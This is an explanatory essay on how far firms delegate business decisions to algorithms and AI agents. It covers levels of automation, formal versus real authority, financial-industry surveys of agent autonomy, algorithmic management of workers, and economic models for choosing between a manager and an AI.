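# Why firms rarely let algorithms make business decisions on their own, and what automated trading shows

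## What it means to give an algorithm control of a decision

Firms use algorithms (procedures that a computer follows step by step) to forecast sales, set prices, plan shifts, assess loans and order stock. Usually a person receives the output and may change or ignore it. Full automation is much rarer. Financial firms in Britain reported fully autonomous decision-making in only 2% of their AI uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

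The term "algorithmic decision-making" doesn't distinguish advising on a decision from making it. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, Dowding and Taylor (2024) apply it to everything from recommender systems that filter a customer's choices to fully autonomous systems. The important question for a firm is whether an algorithm has decision authority, the right to settle what the firm does. A firm delegates a decision to an algorithm when it lets the output take effect without a person approving each case. Delegation is a matter of degree because a firm can hand over some parts of a decision and keep others.

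### The parts of a decision

Digitopoly's *A Simple Tool to Start Making Decisions with the Help of AI* (2018) divides a decision into prediction, judgment, action and outcome, with a home-security company as the example. When an alarm goes off, the company predicts whether an intruder caused it, weighs a missed burglary against a wasted trip, and either sends a guard or does not. If it sends one, it later learns what the guard found.

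*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) defines prediction as using available information to produce missing information, and judgment as working out what each result would be worth. People have to exercise judgment when nobody can write the objective in code.

A shop's weekly order shows how a prediction differs from a decision. Suppose the shop forecasts demand for 120 cartons of oat milk next week, with an even chance of more or fewer and a one-in-ten chance of more than 150. The forecast alone doesn't determine how many cartons to buy. If each missed sale costs the shop 90p and each leftover carton costs 10p to store, an extra carton is worth stocking as long as the chance of selling it is above one in ten, so the shop should start the week with 150. If leftovers are instead thrown away at a loss of 90p each, it should start with 120. With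 20 cartons already on the shelf, the same forecast leads to an order of 130 in the first case and 100 in the second because the objective is different.

The ideas of approval and accountability come from an older literature. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into initiation (someone proposes it), ratification (someone approves it), implementation, and monitoring, which includes handing out rewards. They argued that large companies whose managers own little of them survive by giving initiation and implementation to one set of people and ratification and monitoring to another, so that nobody has exclusive charge of a decision from start to finish.

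Together, these accounts describe six parts of a decision: predicting, setting the objective, choosing, acting, vetoing and answering for the result. Software can control one part without the others. A forecasting tool only predicts. A spending control that blocks every order above £500 only vetoes. A rule that orders 100 cartons whenever stock falls below 40 acts without predicting.

Setting the objective is harder to hand over. Ordering software can apply a ratio of 90p to 10p for years, but somebody first had to decide what an empty shelf costs. Agrawal and his co-authors wrote in 2018 that only people could make such judgments, though they speculated about what would follow once AI learned to predict them. In *From prediction to transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) argued that as predictions become very accurate, decision rights move to wherever judgment is still needed.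 Someone at head office may then decide how much oat milk to order, instead of the person in the shop.

People remain entirely accountable for the result of an algorithm's decision. According to Dowding and Taylor, present systems fall short of moral agency, so nobody can judge their actions as they would a person's. A firm cannot hold its ordering software to account, even though it can switch the software off.

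### Five levels of control

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) ranks AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with tools towards a goal, by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *The Mills Review* (2026), a report on AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, adopts this scale and cautions that not every use will pass through every stage.

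A stock order involves less back-and-forth than an agent's work, so a simpler scale of control fits it. The levels differ mainly in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the software produces | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information only | A forecast | No order goes out |
| 2. Recommendation | A proposed order | No order goes out |
| 3. Default that a person can override | An order with a fixed sending time | The order goes out unchanged |
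| 4. Action inside limits | Orders within bounds that people set | Orders within the bounds go out; others wait |
| 5. Action without case-by-case review or a standing override | Orders | Every order goes out |

Suppose that a street fair on Saturday will raise demand for oat milk to 190 cartons. The manager knows about the fair, but the software has no data on it and calculates an order of 130, which would bring the stock to 150.

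At level 1 the manager reads the forecast, works out the quantity herself, adds 40 for the fair and orders 170. Nobody needs a way to stop the software, because it sends nothing to the supplier. If she forgets the fair and the shelf is empty by Saturday afternoon, she is to blame. A poor forecast would be a weak excuse, since she chose the quantity.

At level 2, her screen shows a proposed order for 130. She still places the order by approving it, and she can stop it by doing nothing. She remains responsible for a stockout, but she can now say in her defence that she followed the recommendation of a system the owner bought.

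At level 3, forgetting about the order no longer stops it. The software sends the order for 130 to the supplier at six on Thursday evening unless she has changed or cancelled that particular order by then. Afterwards the owner will probably ask why she did not raise the figure. That is a fair complaint if she had time to look, and much less fair if 2,000 other orders were on the same screen. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this position, because the nearest person absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

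At level 4 the software sends orders by itself up to a ceiling of 160 cartons, which the owner chose, and anything larger waits for approval. The manager sees a log and can suspend the software and order by hand. If early trade from the stallholders pushes the software's figure up to 170, the order exceeds the ceiling and goes into a queue. If nobody reads the queue, the shop gets no oat milk, and some of the blame belongs to the owner, who set the ceiling and left the queue unattended. The FCA report raises the same concern, that a firm using systems that act with permission comes to depend on how well it set permissions and safeguards in advance.

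At level 5 the software places the orders and the manager shelves the goods when they arrive. Nobody reviews individual orders or has a standing right to reverse them. Head office can rewrite or retire the software, but that affects only future orders and comes too late for Saturday's. The manager can hardly be blamed for an order she could not change. The blame falls on whoever chose the system, and perhaps on the company that sold it.

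### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if she must approve each decision before it takes effect, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can stop it. The manager is in the loop at level 2 (recommendation), on the loop at levels 3 (default) and 4 (bounded action), and out of the loop at level 5. Dowding and Taylor reserve "out of the loop" for systems whose decisions nobody can override case by case.

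"Human in the loop" is often used more loosely than these definitions suggest. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), follows the strict sense, in which a person validates or corrects the output before anything happens. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide to trustworthy AI, requires only that a person be able to intervene in every decision cycle, and adds that even this is often neither possible nor desirable. On that wording, the level 3 default would count as having a human in the loop even in a week when the manager looked at none of the orders, because she could have changed any of them.

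An off switch also makes a person's role hard to classify. The observer in the scale of Feng and colleagues can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. That sounds like being on the loop, but the observer can't correct a single order and leave the rest running. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a fourth phrase, human in command, describes people who determine how the system works at a high level. Head office is in command of the oat-milk software in this sense, even at level 5.

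In algorithmic trading, a computer sets some or all terms of an order, such as timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. It belongs at level 4 when people set limits on the computer's trading and can halt it, but do not approve each order.

### Formal and real authority

The five levels describe rights on paper, which can differ greatly from practice. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever the divisions propose.

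A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but has good reason not to when the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same thing. In the model, the superior learns the merits of the options with probability *E* and the subordinate learns them with probability *e*. If the superior is informed, she picks the option she prefers. Otherwise she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because her own choice would be a guess and some options are very bad. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

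If the ordering software takes the subordinate's place, *e* can be set at 1 for simplicity. A manager who spends 15 seconds on each of 2,000 products needs more than eight hours. If she looks properly at 100 of them and approves the rest, *E* is 0.05, and the software's figure determines the order for 95% of the products, although her name is on every order. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that give subordinates more real authority, and she faces both on a Thursday afternoon.

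Agrawal and colleagues apply the idea to machines. They say a machine has real authority wherever the person with the right to decide does not monitor the decision. Their model shows that leaving some decisions unmonitored can be worthwhile, even though attention would improve them. They assume the machine has no interests of its own. Commercial software may be less neutral because, as Dowding and Taylor point out, designers can favour the seller over the user. A manager who approves everything may then be deferring to the software's vendor.

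The manager has more than formal authority if she would have caught a bad order. A record of unbroken approvals doesn't settle this, because she may have checked every order and agreed with it. The European Union paper similarly treats a process as in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it.

The paper also describes a public agency where the gap was wide. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Client advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority. Some local managers discouraged changes or forbade them. Where changes were forbidden, the arrangement was close to level 5.

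Real authority can also shift from the algorithm to the people who enter its data. A shop manager who can't override an ordering algorithm can still get a bigger delivery by recording a shelf as empty when it holds 20 cartons.

### Directing workers and replacing managers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor, rate or discipline workers. This is different from handing a manager's own decisions to software. When a program schedules shelf-stackers and times their work, the manager may still write its rules, approve the rota and decide whom to dismiss, so she has given up no decisions. Ordering software at level 5 takes over a decision that used to be hers but gives no instructions to staff. A scheduling program that issues the rota without her approval both manages staff and takes over one of her decisions.

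The people harmed by mistakes also differ. Dowding and Taylor distinguish harms to users who have some say in adopting an algorithm from harms to people who have none. An owner who installs ordering software bears the losses from stockouts himself, but a stacker given an unworkable shift had no part in choosing the scheduling software. A firm can therefore use a lot of software to direct its staff while its managers keep every decision they had before, so the amount of such software is poor evidence of how much those managers have delegated.

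## How much control firms have handed over

British financial firms often let AI act within limits but rarely give it full control. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published the fourth round of their survey of AI in the industry on 26 October 2026. Only 2% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents with broad autonomy, but 46% had agents that carry out actions within set rules, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Figures from surveys of other countries and industries vary widely, largely because the surveys measure different things.

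### British financial firms

The regulators heard from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included questions about agents. A firm could report several kinds of agent, so the shares below add up to more than 100%. The regulators used their own categories, which only roughly match the five levels of control.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Nearest level of control |
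|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | 1 or 2 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 4 |
| Act, but need approval for certain actions | 22% | 4 |
| Initiate and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 4 or 5 |

The 2% figure represents two of the 105 firms, so one firm changing its answer would move it by about a percentage point. The 46% figure is more reliable because it represents about 48 firms, and it is evidence against the idea that firms always have a person approve every action. But it doesn't measure how much those firms have delegated. A firm counts the same whether it has one agent that resets staff passwords or hundreds that move money.

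Most of the agents probably do tasks more like resetting passwords. DIGIT reported that the most common types helped staff with office work or coding. Only 16% of firms used agents to communicate automatically with customers, a share that would rise to 34% if firms carried out their plans. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers within the coming year.

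Some of the largest trading firms are just as cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). But a person doesn't necessarily approve every order. A bank can bar AI agents from trading while older software sends its orders by fixed rules, and a question about agents doesn't cover that software.

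The survey is also a weak guide to trends. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole industry, and that both the respondents and the questions changed between rounds. The share of respondents using AI rose from 75% in 2024 to 86% in 2026, but some of that rise may be due to the change in respondents.

In 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. The firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and fully autonomous decision-making in 2%. These are percentages of AI uses, whereas the 2026 question on agents counted firms.

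Some uses were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software makes a range of decisions alone but involves a person in critical or ambiguous ones. The regulators put the share of such uses at "24% of those", apparently meaning 24% of the 55%, or 13% of all uses. If they meant 24% of all uses, the share was nearly twice as large. Either way, semi-autonomous uses were far more common than fully autonomous ones.

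Firms also rated how much each use mattered, based on factors such as the number of customers it affected, the money involved and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. They rated 62% of uses low, 22% medium and 16% high. These overall ratings don't show whether firms automate only unimportant decisions, because the fully autonomous uses were so few that they could all be among the 16% rated high.

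### Agents in other countries and industries

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). These were 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. In the first two groups combined, 52% were adopting AI agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% at the more mature stages the centre calls scaling and transforming. Adoption was higher among financial technology firms (57%) than traditional institutions (45%).

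These stages describe how widely agents have spread through a firm, not how much the agents may decide. A bank that gives every analyst an agent to draft credit reports has scaled its agents without delegating any lending decisions. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) likewise measured spread when it found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

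The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) came closer to measuring delegation when it surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in business and government with the research firm Oxford Economics. In 41% of their organisations, AI agents could make or approve material business decisions. Agents could initiate financial transactions in 21% and sign and execute contracts in 19%.

EY also asked whether leaders trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval. Of the 6% of organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them, 54% trusted agents to do this, compared with 33% of the rest. The overall figure was about a third, so more organisations trust agents to act on transactions without approval than let agents initiate them at all. EY cautions that its comparisons show correlation, not causation. Good controls may make leaders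 more trusting, or leaders who plan to delegate may invest in controls first.

EY's 41% is far higher than Britain's 2%, but the two surveys asked very different questions. Suppose a firm has an agent that pays supplier invoices of up to £5,000 if they match a purchase order. The firm might well tell EY that an agent makes material decisions. In the British survey, the same agent would fall under actions within predefined rules, the category that 46% of firms reported. Firms in the two surveys may therefore be doing much the same thing, although EY's respondents came from many industries and the British ones from finance alone.

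A third survey, by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, found an even higher figure. According to CIO Dive, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms, or 58% of all the firms, gave the agents autonomy. That is unsurprising if "autonomy" includes paying matched invoices up to a ceiling. If it means acting with little human involvement, the result contradicts the British survey. The first reading seems more likely, given how few British firms reported broad autonomy a few months later.

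Bankers expect to delegate much more. In a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). All but one of the 300 banks already used AI somewhere in those decisions, so respondents were forecasting a transfer of authority from staff to existing kinds of tools. The software companies SAS and Microsoft, which produced the study with the research firm FT Longitude, sell products to banks that make this move. Even without that conflict of interest, respondents' expectations for 2031 are poor evidence of what banks will do.

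In the same survey, 42% of the banks had no defined switch for turning off a model that crosses preset boundaries. In EY's survey, 65% of organisations reported that they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. A firm that sets bounds but has no quick way to stop an agent is closer to level 5 than its managers may realise.

### Counting systems, firms or decisions

All these surveys count firms or systems, so they don't measure the share of decisions that software makes alone. Suppose a bank has ten AI systems. One is a fraud filter that allows or blocks 10 million card payments a year without a person's approval. The other nine are advisory tools that each make 1,000 recommendations a year for a person to accept or reject.

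The fraud filter is the only autonomous system among the bank's ten, so a survey that counted systems would put the bank's autonomous share at 10%. But the filter makes 10,000,000 of the bank's 10,009,000 AI-assisted decisions, or 99.9%. If the bank added ten more advisory tools of the same size, only 5% of its systems would be autonomous, but the share of decisions made autonomously would barely change.

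Counting by money gives another result. If the average card payment is £40, the filter controls £400 million a year. If the nine tools advise on business loans that average £500,000, people decide on £4.5 billion of lending. People then control about 92% of the money, even though they make less than 0.1% of the decisions. All these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The share of decisions measures how often software acts without a person, while the share of money is closer to what would worry the bank's board.

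Comparing a share of firms with a share of systems causes a similar problem. The British regulators' figure for full autonomy was 2% in both rounds, but it was a share of AI uses in 2024 and a share of firms in 2026. If 100 firms each had 50 AI systems and let exactly one act entirely alone, 2% of the systems would be fully autonomous, but 100% of the firms would have a fully autonomous system. The matching figures are therefore not evidence that autonomy did not change over the two years, especially since the 2024 question covered every kind of AI and the 2026 question covered only agents.

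Large firms also count for much more in a tally of systems than in a tally of firms. In 2024 the median respondent that used AI had nine uses for it, but the median was 39 among large UK banks and 49 among large international ones. By 2026 the ten respondents with the most systems had 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those rated highly material, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In a tally of firms, each of those ten counts the same as a small lender with a chatbot. If one of them let its fraud and credit systems act alone, the percentage of firms that allow this would rise by only about one point, but the change might affect a very large number of customers.

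### Card payments and advertising

Software has long made decisions in card payments and online advertising at volumes that no staff could handle. When a customer taps a card, the payment network sends a request to the customer's bank, which has to approve or decline it while the customer waits. The card network Visa reported in *Visa Prevents Approximately $25 Billion in Fraud Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that its software had checked more than 127 billion transactions in a year, taking about a millisecond for each. The software scores the risk of fraud and passes the score to the bank.

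Visa's software therefore only gives advice, usually to another computer. The bank's system blocks the payment if the score exceeds a threshold. People set the threshold beforehand, weighing the cost of fraud against the annoyance of customers whose cards are declined. They can also correct mistakes when a customer calls to complain. This is level 4 control, and it would be hard to run card payments at any lower level.

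Advertisers are under similar time pressure. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2017) describes a system in which advertisers bid to show one advert to one visitor while the visitor's page is still loading. The bidding software receives some details of the page and the visitor, estimates the chance of a click and works out a bid. If the estimate is 0.2% and the advertiser values a click at 50p, the showing is worth 0.1p. The advertiser's staff choose the value of a click, the budget and the audience, but they never see the individual bids.

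In both cases, people set the objective in advance and software makes each choice, and a single bad choice costs little. A survey of AI systems could count the whole arrangement as one system at one firm, and might leave it out if the firm considered its bidding program ordinary software.

### How software manages workers

Firms also make large numbers of decisions about their staff. In algorithmic management, each step, from scheduling to discipline, supplies the data for the next. One example is a warehouse where staff pick items off shelves for online orders.

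The software starts with the schedule. It forecasts how many items customers will order in each hour and divides that number by the standard number of items a worker picks per hour. If the forecast for two to three o'clock is 1,800 items and the standard is 120, the firm needs 15 pickers. The software then assigns staff who are available and have not reached their maximum hours.

During the shift, it assigns work by breaking each order into items and sending the next one to the handheld scanner of whichever picker can reach the shelf soonest. It also monitors pickers through the scanners, which record who picked what and when. A long gap between scans appears in the log as idle time, even if the picker was helping a colleague move a pallet.

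After the shift, the software rates each picker against the standard. Someone who picked 672 items in seven hours worked at 96 an hour, which is 80% of the standard. A further rule determines discipline. For instance, anyone below 85% on three shifts in a month receives a warning, and anyone with two warnings drops to the back of the queue for popular shifts.

Because the steps share data, an error in one spreads to the others. Suppose the warehouse starts to stock heavier goods, and a good worker can now pick only 100 items an hour. The software still uses the old standard rate of 120, so it schedules 15 people for 1,800 items when the job needs 18, and by three o'clock the team is 300 items behind. It also rates each worker at 83%, and after three such shifts it warns the whole team, even though the mistake is in the standard rate.

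Whether anyone notices the error in time depends on the level of control at each step. Nobody approves individual picks, since there are thousands a day. A supervisor may have until noon to change the next day's rota, which is level 3 control. If warnings go to her as recommendations, she can see that all 15 pickers failed at once and ask why. If they go straight to the workers, the first person to spot the error may be a worker who has just received a warning.

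Software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers is already widespread. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

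Those rates cover a lot of simple software, because the OECD's definition includes tools that only partly automate a manager's task and tools that do not use AI. A call centre counts as a user if a program times each call and shows the averages to a team leader, and so does a warehouse where software issues warnings by itself. The survey shows that most firms in five of the six countries use software to help direct their staff, but not that most let software direct staff on its own.

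### Why firms start with workers' tasks

Firms seem more willing to apply software to their staff's work than to their managers' choices. The evidence is indirect, because the OECD counted any tool, while the British regulators asked how much autonomy agents had. The surveys also don't establish why firms behave this way, so the explanations here are inferences.

Repetition is probably part of the reason. A warehouse produces thousands of timed picks a day, so a firm can test a new way of assigning work within a week. The same firm may choose a site for a new warehouse once in ten years and not know for another five whether it chose well. The objective is also easier to define for picking than for choosing a site. Items per hour is a crude but usable measure of picking, while the best site depends on rents, roads, wages and what the firm hopes to sell.

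A bad decision about a task also tends to cost the firm less than a bad decision about strategy, and the surveys fit this explanation fairly well. In EY's survey, 83% of organisations used agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching documents, 60% used them for tasks involving customers, and only about a fifth let them initiate transactions or sign contracts. In the Cambridge survey, four of the five most common AI uses were back-office functions. But a mistake that costs the firm little can be expensive for a worker who loses shifts because of it.

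Firms' own checks may add to the difference. *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three roundtables that the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants reported that risk departments, which review other departments' work, were still cautious about AI and might be delaying its use. They mentioned a shortage of AI skills and a wish to be able to demonstrate compliance to supervisors. Some also said that firms usually approve a model by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, and that this no longer works for the most complex models. A scheduling program that divides forecast orders by a standard rate would pass that kind of review much more easily than an agent that decides on loans.

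In the Cambridge survey, 55% of financial firms named the loss of human oversight as a leading risk of AI, compared with 42% of regulators.

Managers' self-interest is another possible explanation. Managers choose which software the firm buys, and a manager has little to gain from a program that takes over the decisions she is paid to make. Software that directs her staff leaves those decisions with her and may make her job easier.

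Card payments and advertising suggest that self-interest doesn't fully explain which decisions firms automate. Firms automated those decisions because they were fast, frequent and individually low-stakes, but the software also wasn't directing anyone's staff, so a better test is a frequent, low-stakes decision that belongs to a manager, such as a shop's weekly stock order. If frequency and low stakes explain the pattern, firms should hand over such decisions nearly as readily as the assignment of picks. If managers keep them even where the software orders better, they either have information that the software lacks or have their own reasons for keeping control.

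## When a firm gains by leaving the decision with a person

A firm can gain by leaving a decision with a manager even if software usually chooses better than she does. She may have relevant facts that the software lacks, such as that a street fair on Saturday will make the store sell out of oat milk. She may also gather such facts only if she gets to make the decision. Economists have modelled both effects, and their models support keeping managers in charge only under fairly narrow conditions.

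### Authority as a reason to find things out

In Aghion and Tirole's model, which separates formal from real authority, gathering information takes effort. Suppose a shop can promote one new product, and some of the candidates would lose a lot of money. Head office is the superior and the shop's manager is the subordinate. The manager can raise *e*, her chance of learning what each product would bring in, by talking to customers and suppliers. Head office learns the same thing with probability *E*.

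If head office has authority, it ignores her whenever it knows the answer itself, so her research affects the choice only in the other 1 − *E* of cases. If the promotion she likes best is worth *b* to her, she gains (1 − *E*)*b* on average from learning the answer.

If she has authority, she gets her favourite whenever she learns the answer. If only head office learns it, she accepts head office's favourite, which is worth β*b* to her, where β is at most 1. Her return on learning is therefore *b* minus the β*Eb* she could expect anyway, or (1 − β*E*)*b*. With *E* at 0.6 and β at 0.5, authority raises the return from 0.4*b* to 0.7*b*, so she does more research.

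In exchange, head office loses control. When it and the subordinate both know which product is best for the firm, she still picks her own favourite, which earns the firm only a fraction α of the best product's profit *B*. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a very well-informed superior should keep the decision, because the subordinate's research adds little. They expect firms to keep control of the activities they know best from experience. Software trained on years of sales data may make head office that well informed about routine stock orders.

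### Choosing between a manager and an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model by giving the firm an AI in place of the superior's own research. The AI identifies the firm's best option with probability *E*, at no extra cost, and otherwise offers nothing. Everyone knows *E*. Events happen in this order:

1. The firm gives the final decision to the manager or to the AI.
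2. The manager chooses how much effort to put into learning what the options are worth.
3. Whichever of the two lacks authority reports its findings, which the other can verify.
4. The holder of authority chooses. If neither has found anything, the firm does nothing and earns nothing.

If the manager has authority, the firm expects to earn *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*, because the AI's recommendation counts only when she has learned nothing. If the AI has authority, the firm expects *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

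Suppose the best promotion would earn €10,000 and the manager's favourite €9,000, so α is 0.9. The AI finds the best promotion half the time. The manager learns the values 75% of the time if she has authority, but only 50% if the AI has it. The figures are invented, but they follow from the simple effort costs that Athey and colleagues use, with β at 0.5.

| | Manager has authority | AI has authority |
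|---|---|---|
| Earnings from the manager's favourite | 75% × €9,000 = €6,750 | 50% × 50% × €9,000 = €2,250 |
| Earnings from the AI's recommendation | 25% × 50% × €10,000 = €1,250 | 50% × €10,000 = €5,000 |
| Total | €8,000 | €7,250 |

The firm earns €750 more by leaving the decision with her. When she and the AI both know the answer, which happens 37.5% of the time, she picks a product that earns €1,000 less, so her authority costs the firm €375 on average. But taking it away would cost €1,125, because she would do less research and would more often have nothing to offer when the AI finds nothing.

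More generally, let *e₁* be her chance of learning the values when she has authority, and *e₀* her chance when she does not. If α is greater than *E*, the AI should have authority only if

(1 − *E*) / (1 − *E*/α) ≥ *e₁*/*e₀*.

In the example, the left side is 1.125 and the right side is 1.5, so the manager should decide. If *E* is at least as large as α, the AI should always have authority, because the manager's favourite then earns no more than the AI's recommendations do on average.

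The firm gains by leaving the decision with the manager only if having authority makes her work harder. If she would work equally hard either way, the right side is 1 and the left side is at least 1, so the firm loses nothing by giving the AI authority. In the example, the firm should leave the decision with her only if losing authority would cut her chance of learning the values from 75% to below about 67%.

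The manager's private information alone does not justify her authority here, because an AI in charge is assumed to use her report whenever it has found nothing. That assumption is too favorable to the AI. Ordering software with no data on a street fair treats its data as complete and orders 130 cartons without asking the manager.

### Why a firm might prefer a less reliable AI

A more reliable AI can leave the firm worse off if the manager responds by doing much less research. With the effort costs in the example, each percentage point added to the AI's success rate lowers her chance of learning the values by one point if the AI has authority, and by half a point if she does. Without an AI, she learns the values for certain and the firm earns €9,000. An AI that succeeds half the time reduces this to €8,000, even if she keeps her authority. The firm earns €9,000 again only when the AI has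 authority and succeeds about 89% of the time.

The result depends on how strongly her effort responds to the AI, and the assumption that she would learn everything if left alone is extreme. If her chance stayed at 75% whatever the AI did, every improvement in the AI would help the firm. Between these extremes, even a modest drop in her effort can be enough for a better AI to harm the firm. Suppose an AI with authority succeeds 20% of the time and the manager 80%. Making the AI one percentage point more reliable then helps only if it lowers her chance by less than about 0.4 of a point.

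Athey and her co-authors name four kinds of AI that might suit a firm. "Replacement AI" is good enough to take over the decision, while "augmentation AI" helps a manager who keeps it. "Unreliable AI" has authority, but the firm deliberately makes it worse than the best available so that people keep working. "Antagonistic AI" leaves the decision with the manager but recommends options she dislikes, which gives her a reason to find a better one. Athey told Miller (2020) about managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI might spur them to read every application so that they could argue for their favourites. The firm would get more effort, but the managers would still make biased choices. Letting the AI overrule them would reduce the bias but lose some of the effort.

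A firm could instead pay people to make an effort, an option both models leave out in their basic form. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who check an AI's output, where a mistake gets through only if the AI makes it and the worker misses it. It cites Bastani and Cachon (2025), who found that under some payment schemes the cost of maintaining workers' effort can grow rapidly as the AI becomes more accurate.

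Suppose a firm pays a worker a bonus for each correct item in a batch of 100. Checking the batch takes €8 worth of effort and catches 80% of the AI's errors. If the AI gets ten items wrong, checking corrects eight of them, so a bonus of €1 per correct item covers the effort. If the AI gets only one wrong, checking corrects 0.8 items on average, and the bonus must rise to €10. The firm's total bill rises from €98 to €998, although the worker catches a tenth as many errors. Giving someone authority over the decision may be a cheaper way to motivate them, but it also becomes less effective as the AI improves, because a manager with a very good AI has less reason to do her own research.

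The evidence on effort is mixed. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment in which people used an AI's help to judge whether statements were true. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the drop was too small to justify giving them less precise information. They contrast this with a setting where Dell'Acqua (2022) found that a less precise AI led to more accurate decisions overall. In one version of the theoretical model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), workers make full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then cut it abruptly. If that is realistic, a firm could improve its AI several times without harm and then see results worsen after the next improvement. A firm should therefore test whether its workers are putting in less effort before it chooses a less precise AI.

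### Stating what each outcome is worth

Someone also has to tell the software what each outcome is worth, as with the shop's oat-milk orders. Suppose a wholesaler has two deliveries running behind and one spare van, which could get either one there on time. The software estimates that, without the van, the delivery to a restaurant has a 60% chance of being late and the delivery to a hospital has a 30% chance. If it prevents the likelier delay, it sends the van to the restaurant. But if a late delivery costs €200 at the restaurant and €1,000 at the hospital, the expected losses are €120 and €300, so the van should go to the hospital.

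In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) assume that this kind of judgment takes effort, because someone has to think through the payoff in each possible situation. They find that prediction and judgment are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable, as long as judgment is not too difficult. When many situations are possible, the effect of better prediction on judgment depends heavily on whether better prediction lets the firm automate the decision.

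With 50 customers and 20 kinds of delay, the wholesaler would have to state 1,000 values before it could automate every choice about the van. A dispatcher only has to judge the delays that happen. If there are two or three a day, that is probably less work than setting 1,000 values in advance, most of which the firm may never use. If the same few delays keep recurring, the firm can write down her valuations once and let the software apply them. So the need for judgment is a better reason to keep a person in charge of unusual decisions than of frequent ones.

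Firms may also put the wrong value into the software because it is easier to measure. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) draws the line for automation between what people can and cannot measure, rather than between routine and non-routine work. It warns that when an AI's ability to optimise outgrows people's ability to oversee it, the measure can improve while what it was meant to track gets worse. If the wholesaler scored its software on the percentage of deliveries made on time, the software would score best by sending the van to the restaurant.

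### A simple rule for overrides

Software recommends a decision, and a manager can override it. The value of an override depends on what she knows that the software doesn't, the mistakes she makes and the time she spends. The following rule illustrates this with invented figures.

- *q* is the share of decisions in which she has useful private information.
- *h* is the share of those decisions in which she acts on it.
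- *g* is the gain each time she does.
- *r* is the share of the other decisions in which she overrides by mistake.
- *c* is the cost of each mistake.

On average, letting her override pays if *qhg* is greater than (1 − *q*)*rc* plus the cost of her time per decision.

Suppose *q* is 5%, *h* is 80%, *g* is €100, *r* is 10% and *c* is €30. In 1,000 decisions, she has useful information 50 times and acts on it 40 times, which gains €4,000. In the other 950, she makes 95 mistaken overrides, which cost €2,850. The net gain is €1,150, or €1.15 per decision, before counting her time. If her time costs €30 an hour, the firm comes out ahead as long as she spends no more than a little over two minutes on each decision.

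If she makes twice as many mistakes, so that *r* is 20%, the loss rises to €5.70 and the firm no longer gains from her overrides, even if her time is free. The break-even value of *r* is about 14%.

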